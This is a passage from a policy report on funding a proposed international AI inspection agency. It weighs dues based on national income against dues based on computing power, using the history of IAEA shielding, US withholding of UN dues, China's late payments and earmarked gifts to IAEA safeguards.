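| Performance of chips delivered since 2022 | 72%, or $288 million | about 10%, or $40 million |
| Performance of chips by owner, end of 2025 | at least 71%, or $284 million | just over 5%, or $20 million |
| Power capacity planned for 2030 | 72.8%, or $291 million | 5.2%, or $21 million |
| "Intelligent computing", Chinese institute | 31%, or $124 million | 39%, or $156 million |

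China's share varies almost eightfold across these measures, but the American share is around 70 per cent on all of them except the Chinese institute's.

Some capacity does not appear in official records. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because little is public. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics offer a partial check, since both countries should record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

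Basing dues on computing power would make this problem worse by giving countries a financial reason to hide chips from inspectors. It would also give inspectors a stake in their own findings. If they discovered an undeclared cluster with 1 per cent of the world's computing power, the host's dues would rise by nearly $4 million and everyone else's would fall. The host could then dispute the inspection as an attempt to raise its bill. Basing dues on national income avoids this conflict because inspectors' findings would not change a country's income statistics.

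### How much the agency would depend on its largest payer

If the United States stopped paying and the other members agreed to cover the loss, their combined dues on the UN scale would have to rise from $312 million to $400 million, an increase of 28 per cent. That would be painful but possible. On the computing key, their dues would have to rise from $112 million to $400 million, more than three and a half times as much. Most of those governments would be paying for inspections of American data centres without the American government's support.

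The more closely dues track computing power, the more the agency depends on the country it most needs to inspect. This dependence matters more because large payers can be unreliable. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, report that the United States and China together are due to pay 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget and have increasingly paid late. In June 2026, the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half of its members, including some of the largest, had not yet paid, according to the European Union's statement to the IAEA's board, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

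Carlson and Tilemann call the payment delays bullying and warn that such delays could influence the IAEA's priorities, though they do not identify an inspection or finding that changed as a result. Even though the IAEA bases members' shares on national income, late payment by two countries was enough to put its work at risk. If an AI agency based shares on computing power instead of using the UN scale, the same two countries' combined share would rise from 42 per cent to 82 per cent.

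### Ceilings, mixed keys and separate votes

The obvious remedy is a ceiling on any one member's share. The UN sets its ceiling by resolution and can change it with the next scale of assessments. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, has a 25 per cent ceiling in its constitution, which is much harder to amend.

If shares were based on computing power but capped at 22 per cent, they would be close to those on the UN scale. The American share would fall from 72 to 22 per cent, and the other members would have to cover 78 per cent. If they divided that in proportion to their computing power, China's share would rise to nearly 28 per cent, so the cap would apply to China as well. The United States and China would then pay 22 per cent each and the other members together 56 per cent, compared with 22, 20 and 58 per cent on the UN scale.

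Countries in the middle would make up the difference. Together they have 18 per cent of the world's computing power but would pay 56 per cent of the budget, about 3.1 times their share. A country with 2 per cent of the computing power would owe roughly $25 million. That would be a strange result for a formula meant to charge the countries that create the most work, and it might discourage smaller countries with a few large data centres from joining.

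A lower ceiling on the UN scale would do more to protect the agency. At 10 per cent, the United States and China would owe $40 million each. The other members' dues would rise by 38 per cent, taking Japan's from $27.7 million to about $38 million. No single country could then cut off more than a tenth of the budget. Japan and the European members would have to pay more so that two richer governments could pay less. In return, they would get an agency that could survive a dispute with either government, but that benefit would be hard to explain to their finance ministries.

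Negotiators could also combine the two formulas. If half of each member's share came from the UN scale and half from computing power, the United States would owe $188 million, China $60 million and the rest $152 million. Every ten percentage points of weight moved from income to computing would add $20 million to the American bill. To keep the American share below a third, negotiators would have to limit computing power to less than 23 per cent of the formula. Dues would then do little to reflect who builds AI, and the agency would still rely on the United States for a larger share of its budget than the UN does now.

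CERN separates votes from payments, which Curl sees as a way to give developing countries more say. Some separation would be essential if dues were based on computing power, because votes in proportion to dues would give the United States 72 per cent of the total, enough to pass any decision alone, even one that needed a two-thirds majority.

However, equal votes give the large payers a serious complaint. The 129 UN members with the smallest assessments make up two-thirds of the membership, enough to adopt a budget under the UN Charter, and together they owe 1.73 per cent of it. In a $400 million agency with the same rules and the UN scale, countries paying $6.9 million between them could decide how to spend the other $393 million. A large payer that expects to lose those votes has more reason to stop paying, which the voting rules cannot prevent. Requiring a budget to win the support of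 a majority of members, and of members who together pay more than half of it, would answer the complaint, but under a computing key it would give the United States a veto.

Equal votes therefore help limit capture in the agency's meetings but do little about financial pressure. Of the remedies here, a low ceiling on an income key reduces that pressure most directly, but it also shifts the most cost onto the countries least involved in building AI.

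### The IAEA's shielding discount

Members can still bargain over exceptions to an agreed formula. The IAEA starts from the UN scale and adjusts it for differences in membership. It charges the largest payer a base rate of 25 per cent, keeps the smallest payers at 0.001 per cent and multiplies everyone else's UN percentage by about 0.962, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). At these base rates, the United States would owe $100 million of a $400 million AI agency budget, and China would owe $77 million.

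The IAEA then divides its budget in two. For 2026 it proposed €172 million for safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, and €267 million for everything else. Members pay their base rates for everything else, but some have long paid less than that for safeguards under an arrangement called shielding.

*What Price Nuclear Governance?* (Findlay, 2016) traces shielding to the sharp rise in inspection costs after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Developing countries objected to paying for inspections of a nuclear industry that belonged mostly to the developed world. In 1971 the IAEA's board gave a discount to countries whose income per person was less than a third of the average in the ten richest members. The discount covered most members, and the richest countries made up the difference.

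The objection was much the same as the case for a computing key, since both held that the countries with the industry should pay for inspecting it. But the board tied the discount to income, not to nuclear activity, and some of the shielded countries later became rich enough to build large nuclear industries. In 2015 shielded members saved over €6.1 million, with ten countries accounting for €4.3 million of that. China saved the most, nearly €1.8 million, or a little under 30 per cent of the total. By then it had the world's second-largest economy, nuclear weapons and a growing number of reactors. The United States paid an extra €2 million to help cover the discounts.

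These sums were small, and shielding did not reduce the IAEA's total income, because other members paid the difference. Nothing in Findlay's account suggests that China used the discount to influence inspections. The arrangement is better evidence of how slowly members correct an exception that favours some of them. Shielded countries' contributions began to rise gradually in the 1990s, and members later agreed to end shielding on a separate timetable for each of four categories of country.

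Fixed categories produced new anomalies. Greece lost its discount in 2012, during a debt crisis, because its category was based on its 2006 income and the rules did not allow a country to move back. Saudi Arabia, which was richer than Greece by 2015, still had a discount. Congo and Papua New Guinea joined too late to get one and paid the full rate, despite being poorer than most countries with discounts. The UN scale handles such changes better because statisticians recalculate every country's income and low-income deduction for each new scale.

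Findlay wanted the board to abolish shielding immediately for everyone except the least developed countries and urged China to give up its discount voluntarily. Instead, a gradual phase-out is now mostly complete. Under the scale that the IAEA's Director General proposed for 2026, China's category, whose transition ended in 2024, pays its full base rate for safeguards, and the category with the longest timetable pays 88 per cent of its base rate. The IAEA still lists 122 countries as shielded, but many of them no longer receive a discount.

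The remaining discounts may last slightly longer than members expected. Findlay gave end dates of 2017, 2022 and 2030 for the three slower categories, but the first two transitions ended in 2019 and 2024. If the final category's 25-year transition also started in 2008, as those dates imply, it will end in 2032, 61 years after the board introduced the discount. An AI agency that offered a similar concession to countries with few data centres would need to recalculate eligibility with every new scale, since a country can build a large computing cluster much faster than a nuclear industry.

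## What has the United States gained by withholding its dues to the United Nations?

The United States has withheld part of its UN dues on and off since 1980, and in return for paying it has got a lower bill, a budget process in which it can block what it dislikes, and an internal inspector. It usually named what it wanted, so the record is fairly good evidence of what a large payer can get by withholding. In most of these disputes, it did not accuse the UN of breaching its founding treaty, the Charter.

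### The duty to pay and the penalty

Article 17 of the UN Charter gives the General Assembly the power to approve the budget and requires members to pay the shares the Assembly assigns them. It makes no exception for a member that voted against a programme or thinks the Secretariat runs it badly. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, describes payment as a legal obligation that a country accepts when it joins.

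Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two full years, counting the regular budget and peacekeeping together. The Assembly can let a debtor keep its vote if it cannot pay for reasons beyond its control, such as a war or a financial collapse.

If a member's dues are the same every year, it keeps its vote under Article 19 as long as it owes less than two years' dues, so it can pay nothing for almost two years. After that, it must pay about one year's dues annually to keep its vote, but Article 19 doesn't require it to repay the old debt. The UN charges no interest, so in effect every member can borrow nearly two years' dues from the others for as long as it likes.

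The penalty also applies only in the General Assembly. A permanent member of the Security Council keeps its seat and veto however much it owes, and those rights matter most to the five governments that have them.

### The Soviet Union and France refuse to pay

Two other permanent members of the Security Council, the Soviet Union and France, tested these rules before the United States did. The UN sent a force to Egypt after the Suez invasion of 1956 and another to the Congo in 1960, and the General Assembly divided the cost among all members. The Congo operation cost more each year than the UN's regular budget. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force, arguing that only the Security Council, where it had a veto, could authorise and finance military operations. France refused to pay for the Congo operation.

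The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization" that members had to share. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the Court advised by nine votes to five that they were. It reasoned that the Security Council has primary but not exclusive responsibility for peace, and that the UN is presumed to stay within its powers when it acts to fulfil one of its stated purposes. The Charter has no procedure for striking down an Assembly decision, so each UN body must judge the limits of its own authority, at least at first.

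Bohdan Winiarski, the Court's president, dissented. He thought that refusing to pay might be the only protest open to a loyal member when the majority had made a decision that the Charter did not allow. This is probably the best legal argument for withholding dues as a financial check, but it is narrow because it does not cover lawful programmes that a member merely considers wasteful.

The opinion was advisory, and neither government paid. By the time the Assembly met in December 1964, the Soviet debt had passed the two-year limit. The United States wanted to apply Article 19, but other members feared that the Soviet Union would walk out of the UN if the Assembly did. So the Assembly avoided voting. It settled what it could by consensus, filled vacant seats through private consultations and postponed most of the rest. The only formal vote came in February 1965, when Albania forced one on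 a procedural motion.

In August 1965 the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, gave up the attempt and said that if other members could make exceptions to the shared duty to pay, the United States reserved the right to make its own for strong and compelling reasons. His statement did not amend the treaty, but other governments could now expect the United States to withhold payments too.

Unlike most later withholders, the Soviet Union claimed a breach of mandate, but the Court rejected the claim. The Soviet Union arguably got its way anyway, because the Security Council, rather than the Assembly, has created every peacekeeping force since then. Smaller debtors, including Iran and Venezuela, have lost their votes under Article 19, but members have never applied it to a country whose departure might have wrecked the organisation.

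### Five American attempts

| Years | American demand | Money held back | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | Budget votes weighted by contribution | A fifth of regular dues | The Assembly moved to consensus budgeting |
| 1993–94 | An independent inspector | A tenth of regular dues | The Assembly created an inspection office |
| Since 1994 | A 25 per cent limit on the American peacekeeping share | Everything the UN charges above 25 per cent | The share fell, but only to 26.15 per cent |
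| 1999–2001 | Lower shares and other reforms | Nearly $1 billion | The regular-budget ceiling fell from 25 to 22 per cent |
| 2025–26 | Job cuts, pension changes and fewer senior posts, among others | Most of two years' dues | A smaller budget, with most specific demands unresolved |

**Consensus budgeting.** In the early 1980s the United States paid 25 per cent of the UN's regular budget but had only one vote in a General Assembly of more than 150 members, so developing countries could pass a budget over its objection. Nancy Kassebaum, a Republican senator, and Gerald Solomon, a Republican congressman, sponsored a 1985 law that cut American payments to 20 per cent of the budget unless the UN gave large contributors more say. They wanted votes on budget matters to be proportional to contributions.

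The Assembly did not agree to that change, which would have departed from the rule of one country, one vote. In December 1986 it adopted a process in which a committee of members agrees by consensus on the size and priorities of the budget before the Assembly acts. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) treats this process as the Assembly's response to the law. The Charter still required only a two-thirds vote to pass a budget, but the need for consensus gave the United States something close to a veto.

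Consensus gives every other member state, including China and Russia, the same power as the United States to hold up the budget. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), China and Russia have long led efforts in the budget committee to cut human rights posts and defund investigations. The United States used to be among the main governments resisting those cuts.

The majority was using votes that the Charter gave it, so the 1985 law was not a response to a breach of mandate. The United States used its funding to change how the majority used those votes. That is closer to capture than to a check, but it is a mild case, because the new process also protects small members from large ones and did not give Washington control over anything the UN published.

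The withholding also led to late payments that outlasted the dispute. President Ronald Reagan eventually released the money, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*, but the State Department had begun paying certain dues late and never caught up. Some American money still arrives about a year after the UN asks for it, even when the United States has no complaint.

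**An internal inspector.** In the early 1990s, members of Congress and the Clinton administration thought the UN did a poor job of investigating its own waste and fraud. Congress held back a tenth of regular dues until the UN had an independent office with powers like those of the inspectors general who audit American government departments. In July 1994 the General Assembly set up the Office of Internal Oversight Services, which audits, inspects and investigates the Secretariat's work.

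This is the closest example of a financial check in the American record. The demand was specific, anyone could see whether the UN had met it, and every member that paid dues benefited. The sum withheld was small enough for the UN to keep working while members negotiated. The case still falls short of the test set out earlier, because nothing in the Charter required an inspector and only one payer applied the pressure. The American executive branch and other governments also favoured better oversight, so withholding the money may only have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

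Congress had used financial pressure to obtain the new office, but the office depended for part of its income on some of the programmes it inspected. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the inspectors had to negotiate with the managers of some UN programmes over payment for auditing them. A manager who did not want an audit could decline to fund it.

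In 1994, Congress passed a separate law limiting US payments to 25 per cent of UN peacekeeping costs. The UN was charging the United States roughly 30 per cent at the time and kept billing at its own rate, so the difference became debt.

Congress often waived the cap until 2017, then stopped. Human Rights Watch reports that the cap alone had produced more than $1 billion of arrears by the time American payments largely stopped in 2025. At the current rate of 26.15 per cent and a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, the cap adds about $59 million a year. The United States has kept that money, but the debt counts towards the two-year limit in Article 19, so each year of the cap reduces how much it can withhold for other reasons before reaching that limit.

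**The Helms-Biden deal.** By the late 1990s the United States owed so much that it was in danger of losing its vote in the General Assembly. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, was blocking payment of the arrears. In 1999 he and Joe Biden, then the committee's senior Democrat, agreed on a law that would release nearly $1 billion in instalments as the UN met a list of conditions. The most valuable conditions were lower American shares of the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets.

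In December 2000 members lowered the regular-budget ceiling to 22 per cent and agreed to reduce the American share of peacekeeping costs in steps. Governments had already set their budgets for 2001, so Ted Turner, who had funded the United Nations Foundation, gave about $34 million to cover the first year's gap. In October 2001 the UN's management chief expected unpaid dues to fall from $1.9 billion to about $600 million, according to UN News. He also gave reporters the unusual news that the UN had more cash than it currently needed.

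This was the most successful of the five in financial terms. Three percentage points of the 2026 budget come to about $104 million a year, which other members now pay. In return, the United States only had to pay dues it already owed. It got a discount, which would be a stretch to call capture, since a lower share does not change an inspector's report or a Secretary-General's appointment. It was certainly not responding to a breach. This sets a bad precedent for any agency with a dominant payer, because it suggests that a government that stays in debt long enough can have its future bills reduced as part of the settlement.

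### The money runs out

The withholding that began in 2025 is much larger. After returning to office that January, President Donald Trump ordered a review of American membership in international organisations, and payments to the regular budget stopped. ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that the administration paid the UN nothing in 2025. That seems true only of the regular budget, because the Congressional Research Service records a transfer of about $680 million for peacekeeping that October.

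The UN got through the autumn of 2025 by borrowing $250 million from its working capital fund, $226.9 million from its second reserve and $130 million from closed war crimes tribunals. Jose Navarro, a financial controller, gives these figures in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). The UN still nearly ran out of cash in December and ended the year with a record $1.57 billion of regular dues unpaid.

On 28 January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned all members about UN finances in a letter (ARY News, *UN seeks clarity on when US will pay dues, and how much*, 2026). He said the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" unless members paid or changed the financial rules, and that cash for the regular budget could run out by July, as Newsday reported. In February the United States paid $160 million of the $2.196 billion it owed to that budget. By May the UN had enough cash to last until mid-August.

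Members first reformed the rule that credited unspent money to all members, including debtors. The rule would have cost the UN $420 million in January 2027, about 13 per cent of the 2026 regular budget, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). If that sum were divided in proportion to members' dues, the United States would have received about $92 million in credit, largely because of a shortage caused by its own non-payment.

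The Assembly adopted the change on 30 June as a four-year trial (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, compared the reform to keeping a damaged boat afloat until it reaches the coast. The reform removed a perverse reward for withholding dues but brought in no new money, and Ramanathan still expected the regular budget to run out of cash after August.

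China and the United States then made large payments within a few weeks of each other. China had paid its regular dues in full by September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The United States paid $102 million for peacekeeping on 11 September and $725 million to the regular budget on 15 September.

### What the September payment bought

Washington gave no immediate explanation when the planned payment became public in August, according to *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The most likely explanation is that it wanted to avoid losing its vote under Article 19. In a 2025 essay, *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, the former UN official Eugene Chen estimated that the United States would need to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027. It had paid $987 million in 2026 by the end of September.

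US arrears appear to be only slightly below the level at which the country would lose its General Assembly vote. That limit is roughly $4.3 billion, an estimate of US dues for the last two regular and peacekeeping budgets at current rates; the exact figure depends on what the UN billed. On 30 September the United States still owed $4.26 billion, including $2.95 billion for peacekeeping and $1.31 billion for the regular budget, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). After the $725 million payment, UN spokesman Farhan Haq said the United States no longer risked losing its vote in 2027, according to RYT9's *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026, in Thai).

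Chen had thought it highly unlikely that the United States would pay that much, and expected it to lose its vote in 2027 or 2028. He was wrong about 2027. The episode suggests that Article 19 has some force even against a permanent member hostile to much of the UN's work, but only when its arrears are near the limit. For most of 2025 and 2026, the same government could leave its regular dues unpaid without penalty.

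How long this will hold depends partly on how much Washington values the vote and partly on Congress. *Should the US keep paying billions to the United Nations?*, an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, argues that the country should not pay billions to keep one vote in a hostile organisation. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration requested about $292 million for dues to all international organisations, well under half of what the United States owes to the UN's regular budget alone, and nothing for the UN's main peacekeeping account. Congress rejected similar proposals during Trump's first term. If it accepts this one, the United States will have almost no allowance left to draw on and will probably face the same choice again before January 2028.

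### What the UN gave up

Some of the American demands have been public since early 2025, but they became more concrete in April 2026. The administration reportedly circulated a document promising to pay a "significant" part of its debt that year if the Secretary-General carried out certain reforms, including changes to staff pensions and the removal of more senior posts. According to Human Rights Watch, the administration also wants to stop China from paying into a discretionary fund. That demand has little to do with efficiency. It could be an attempt to keep a rival from capturing part of the UN, or to protect America's own influence there.

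The UN has become smaller. The 2026 budget was about 7 per cent below the previous year's and abolished some 2,900 posts. In October 2026, Guterres said 3,116 regular-budget posts had been cut, according to Global Issues. He also proposed abolishing some high-level posts in 2027 and downgrading 14 others, which would partly meet the April demand.

It is hard to say how much of this the United States obtained by withholding its dues. Guterres launched the UN80 reforms in March 2025 and presented them as a way to make the UN more effective. China and a group of developing countries also supported reform, but objected to treating it as a matter of cutting budgets and staff. Unpaid dues also force the UN to cut jobs, whether or not it agrees with the United States about staffing.

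According to Navarro, the American mission in New York claims that the 2026 budget saves the United States $570 million in assessments. That cannot be a single year's saving on the regular budget, which fell from $3.72 billion to $3.45 billion. The American share of that cut, at 22 per cent, is about $59 million.

Congress's own conditions have produced less. A law for the 2026 fiscal year withholds 10 per cent of the money for certain UN bodies until the Secretary of State reports progress on matters such as open audits, whistleblower protection, staff vetting and anti-Israel bias. It also calls for written agreements giving American auditors timely access to financial data, but no UN body had signed one by June 2026. In January, according to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department's inspector general had found that the bureau responsible for UN reform "struggled to identify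 practical performance indicators" for measuring results. Without a way to measure results, the United States will find it difficult to decide when to resume payment.

The UN also faces more than one negotiator on the American side. When the administration notified Congress of the September payments, some Republicans objected that the notices did not fully address their complaints about UN staffing and ideology. One congressional aide wanted firmer language on withholding money from the agency for Palestinian refugees. Guterres could satisfy the State Department and still face a congressional committee that wanted more concessions.

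Few of these demands rest on a documented breach of the Charter, and one government has pressed them outside any agreed procedure. The episode is therefore a worse financial check than the 1994 inspector. The evidence for capture is mixed. The UN's staffing and priorities have moved in a direction Washington favoured, but there is no sign that the UN has changed a particular report or finding in return for payment.

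### The damage spreads beyond the dispute

Only a small part of the American debt is tied to a specific grievance. The United States counts about $153.4 million as "policy-based withholdings", including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council and money for Palestinian refugees. That is less than 4 per cent of what the UN said it owed at the end of September. Washington says the UN's total is much too high, but that figure would have to be far lower for these withholdings to make up most of it.

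The shortage has forced the UN to cut work that US officials had not singled out. Its human rights office carried out 5,000 missions in 2025, down from 11,000 in 2024, partly because voluntary donations also fell. Many teams investigating atrocities had only 40 to 60 per cent of their planned staff. In February 2025, the Human Rights Council ordered an inquiry into abuses in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, but the inquiry did not hire its first team members until June 2026.

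For an inspectorate, the most worrying part of the record may be that a government accused of atrocities gained 16 months with no inquiry team to investigate it, and did not have to pay or threaten anyone. An AI agency whose largest payer withheld its dues over staff pensions might stop inspecting data centres in a country uninvolved in the dispute. Anyone who looked only for reports that a donor had softened would miss this, because the agency would not have written the reports.

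A government can be more selective with its peacekeeping dues, because the UN sends a separate bill for almost every mission and the government can pay for the ones it likes. Chen calls the American method à la carte. In 2025 the United States signalled that it would pay for missions in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Lebanon and for a support office in Haiti, while leaving other bills unpaid. The overall shortage was still so large that in October 2025 Guterres asked all missions to cut spending by 15 per cent and send home a quarter of their uniformed personnel.

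After the September payments, $528.3 million of the US debt was for missions that had already closed, according to Karymova (2026), in *Дюжаррик*, a Russian report quoting the UN spokesman Stéphane Dujarric. The UN often owes such money to the countries that supplied the troops.

Billing members separately for each programme would protect most of an AI agency's work from a dispute over one of them, but it would also let a member stop funding inspections while paying for everything else. The UN's experience suggests that neither separate bills nor a shared one solves the problem, since separate bills make it easier to target a programme and withholding from a shared bill also harms programmes that aren't in dispute.

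### China pays late

In some years, China has damaged the UN's cash flow almost as much as the United States has, by paying late. It completed its 2024 payment on 27 December, four days before the budget year ended, and its 2025 payment on 29 October. On 18 August 2026, it was still not on the list of members that had paid in full for that year. Human Rights Watch estimates that China's delays and the American shortfall together left the UN without nearly half of its regular income for most of 2024 and 2025.

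China does not appear to have attached a public demand to its late payments, so they do not count as withholding in the sense used here. They may still give China influence, because a Secretary-General who does not know whether a fifth of the budget will come in March or December has a reason to avoid annoying Beijing, even if no one mentions the connection. But this is a guess about motives, and late payment alone is not enough to support it.

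China openly tries to steer UN spending through the budget process. Diplomats told Human Rights Watch that Chinese and Russian members of the advisory committee, who are supposed to act as independent experts, essentially follow their governments' lead on human rights posts. China also tried, with Russian support, to defund many such posts during the latest peacekeeping negotiations. These efforts are better evidence than the late payments that China is using the budget to pursue its own interests, and it could make them even with its dues fully paid.

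The June 2026 reform may do less about late payment than about non-payment. Under the new rule, according to Human Rights Watch, the UN must still refund money that it received but did not use. The Secretariat can hardly spend a payment that arrives four days before the end of the year. If the controller treats that payment as ordinary unspent money, some of it will still go back to members as credit, including a share for the late payer.

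### Is there a right to withhold?

The Congressional Research Service reports that some American policymakers object that the United States supplies more of the UN budget than any other member but has minimal influence over how it is spent. Others think the United States should use its position as the top contributor to push for reforms and to defund bodies that act against its interests. Supporters of withholding can note that the UN created the kind of inspector Congress wanted within about a year of losing a tenth of the American dues, after nearly 50 years without one.

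Opponents of withholding in Washington argue mostly that it weakens American influence. They say a government that does not pay has trouble persuading others to adopt its reforms, and that China or Russia may fill the positions it leaves empty. The events of 2026 support this only in part. China's standing probably rose when it paid in full while the United States did not, but the UN also adopted cuts of the kind the Americans had asked for.

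The legal objection to withholding dues applies whoever gains from it. Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, members pay the organization's expenses in shares set by the General Assembly. India told the Assembly's budget committee in October 2026 that "full, timely and unconditional payment" is every member's obligation under the Charter, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). India also noted that a single state owed more than 90 per cent of the arrears on the regular budget. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, complained that one member leaves a disproportionate share unpaid despite being able to pay (United Nations, 2026).

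American law is not a defence either, because a country generally cannot cite its own statutes to justify breaking a treaty. The 25 per cent cap therefore binds the State Department but not the UN. Goldberg's 1965 statement has more political than legal weight, but it exposes some inconsistency on all sides, because members that let the Soviet Union and France escape the penalty are poorly placed to insist that the rule has no exceptions.

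Navarro suggests that a government with an objection should state it, itemise what it is withholding and why, and then negotiate. This would be clearly better than unexplained arrears, because other members could judge whether the complaint was fair and the UN would know what it had to do to be paid. But the Charter does not offer this as a remedy, and itemised withholding would still breach Article 17.

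Human Rights Watch wants stronger penalties and points to the International Labour Organization, which cancelled a senior American official's appointment as its deputy head because American payments were late. This penalizes a debtor before it owes two years' dues, but it also makes a staff appointment depend on money, which is uncomfortably close to what an agency should prevent.

A member that thinks the UN has acted outside its powers can still use Winiarski's argument. Congress did not rely on it in the laws of 1985, 1994 and 1999, when it sought more say, better oversight and a smaller bill. A member can seek all of these while paying its dues. A government with a complaint about the UN's powers can also ask the Assembly to put the question to the World Court, as members did in 1961, though it might lose.

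## What happens to an inspectorate that depends on earmarked gifts?

A government can stop making gifts to an agency without breaking any obligation, whereas withholding its UN dues breaches a treaty. For decades the IAEA has used gifts to help pay for its nuclear inspections, which it calls safeguards. Its donors have clearly influenced what it works on, but it is much harder to establish whether they have influenced its inspectors' conclusions.

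### Three pots of money

Assessed contributions pay for the IAEA's regular budget, which was $417.9 million in 2022, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Safeguards received $160.6 million of that, and the rest went to nuclear safety, nuclear science, management and other programmes.

The Technical Cooperation Fund pays for projects that bring nuclear technology to developing countries, for example in health, nutrition and agriculture. Contributions are voluntary, although members agree on a target for the fund and a suggested share for each country. EU governments are among its main contributors.

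The IAEA calls voluntary money outside its regular budget and its Technical Cooperation Fund "extrabudgetary" funding. Donors usually earmark it. In 2022 they gave $118.5 million in cash this way, along with equipment, laboratory work and training that the IAEA does not value in its accounts.

| Use of cash in 2022, excluding the Technical Cooperation Fund | Regular budget | Extrabudgetary funding | Gifts as a share of the total |
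|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | $160.6 million | $27.4 million | 15% |
| Everything else | $257.3 million | $91.1 million | 26% |
| Total | $417.9 million | $118.5 million | 22% |

Safeguards therefore relied less on gifts than the rest of the agency did. But the United States gave $89.8 million of the extrabudgetary cash, or 76 per cent. It also paid about 25 per cent of the regular budget, so its share of the combined funding was about 36 per cent.

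The IAEA's 25 per cent base rate for its largest payer does not limit gifts. An AI agency that capped each member's dues at 10 per cent but accepted unlimited gifts could end up as dependent on its largest payer as an agency with no cap. To prevent this, it would also have to limit how much each member may give voluntarily.

### How inspections came to need gifts

According to Findlay, the IAEA's budget had zero real growth, rising only with inflation, for most of the thirty years before 2016. In that time it gained members, its inspections became more thorough, and it took on difficult cases in Iraq, North Korea and Iran. Findlay considers it one of the most efficient bodies in the UN system and thinks tight budgets helped to keep it compact. Over the long run, tight budgets also left it with ageing buildings, too few people and outdated tools.

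Carlson and Tilemann trace the policy to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large, mostly Western contributors. In the 1960s the group began discussing how to restrain the costs of UN bodies, and from the 1980s it imposed zero real growth. It later moved to zero nominal growth, under which a budget does not rise even with inflation. Some of the same governments then made gifts to the programmes they considered vital.

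If an agency's budget is frozen, inflation soon opens a gap that donors can fill. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a fixed budget buys only 86 per cent as much after five years (1/1.03⁵). The IAEA's proposed budget for 2026 is €439 million, and the agency would need about €509 million to buy the same amount five years later. A donor that offered the missing €70 million would be paying for 14 per cent of the agency's work, although members had never voted to hand that work over.

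Gifts are an expensive way to fund an inspectorate if a donor only wants more inspections. Adding $1 million to the regular budget costs the United States about $250,000, because other members pay the rest, while a $1 million gift costs it the full amount. A government might still prefer a gift because it can choose what the money buys, or because other members refuse to raise the regular budget, so a gift alone doesn't prove that the donor wants control.

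Other members have had reasons to refuse a larger inspection budget. Many developing countries joined the IAEA for help with nuclear technology, and they have long expected spending on that help to keep pace with spending on inspections. Findlay calls this linkage "stultifying". With a gift for safeguards, a donor can pay for a new camera system without also persuading members to pay for more technical aid.

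The American share of safeguards funding was almost 40 per cent in 1997 and about a third in 2013. Judging by GAO's figures, it was still close to a third in 2022. If the United States paid 25 per cent of the safeguards part of the regular budget, that came to about $40 million. It gave another $17.6 million in cash, which brought its contribution to $58 million out of $188 million, or 31 per cent. Adding the $13.1 million of American goods and services, but none from other countries, would raise the share to 35 per cent. The true share depends on the value of the goods and services other countries gave, which nobody has calculated.

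Years of tight limits on dues have not made safeguards steadily more dependent on the United States. But the agency needs gifts for ordinary work. IAEA officials told GAO that they rely on extrabudgetary cash for activities that the regular budget doesn't fund. They have responded mainly by looking for more donors. By January 2024, 23 countries and the European Commission had safeguards support programmes, three more than in 2021.

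In May 2026 the EU warned the IAEA's budget committee that several consecutive zero-nominal-growth budgets had amounted to cuts in real terms, and that safeguards would probably need more money as the amount of nuclear material under inspection grew (EU 2026). It then accepted another such budget for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus". When budgets are set by consensus, the members who want the least spending can limit the total.

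### Who decides what the gifts buy

The IAEA handles gifts for safeguards fairly carefully. Every two years its safeguards department publishes a plan that lists the capabilities it lacks and the help it needs to obtain them. Officials turn the plan into specific requests, called tasks, and send them to the donors' support programmes. A government can fund a task, do the work itself or decline it. A shared database records who is doing each task.

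Each gift had to match a request from the agency, which could name the country, or even the American laboratory, it wanted for the job. This is much better than letting each donor invent its own project. In 2022 the database held 410 tasks, of which the United States had accepted 105, the European Commission 35, Russia 12 and China 3.

Donors still influence the list before anyone publishes it. IAEA officials decide where to send requests partly based on what they know about each country's interests, priorities and resources. An official who expects every donor to reject an idea has little reason to put much work into it. In Washington, the Department of Energy chairs a committee that then decides which tasks to accept and fund. The committee also includes members from the State Department, the Defense Department and the nuclear regulator.

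Suppose an AI agency listed ten needs and donors funded six. Each gift would fit the agency's plan, and an auditor might find nothing wrong with any of them. But if the four unfunded needs all involved closer inspection of the donors' own companies, the donors would have shaped the programme by what they declined to fund. The agency could expose this by publishing both its funded and unfunded requests.

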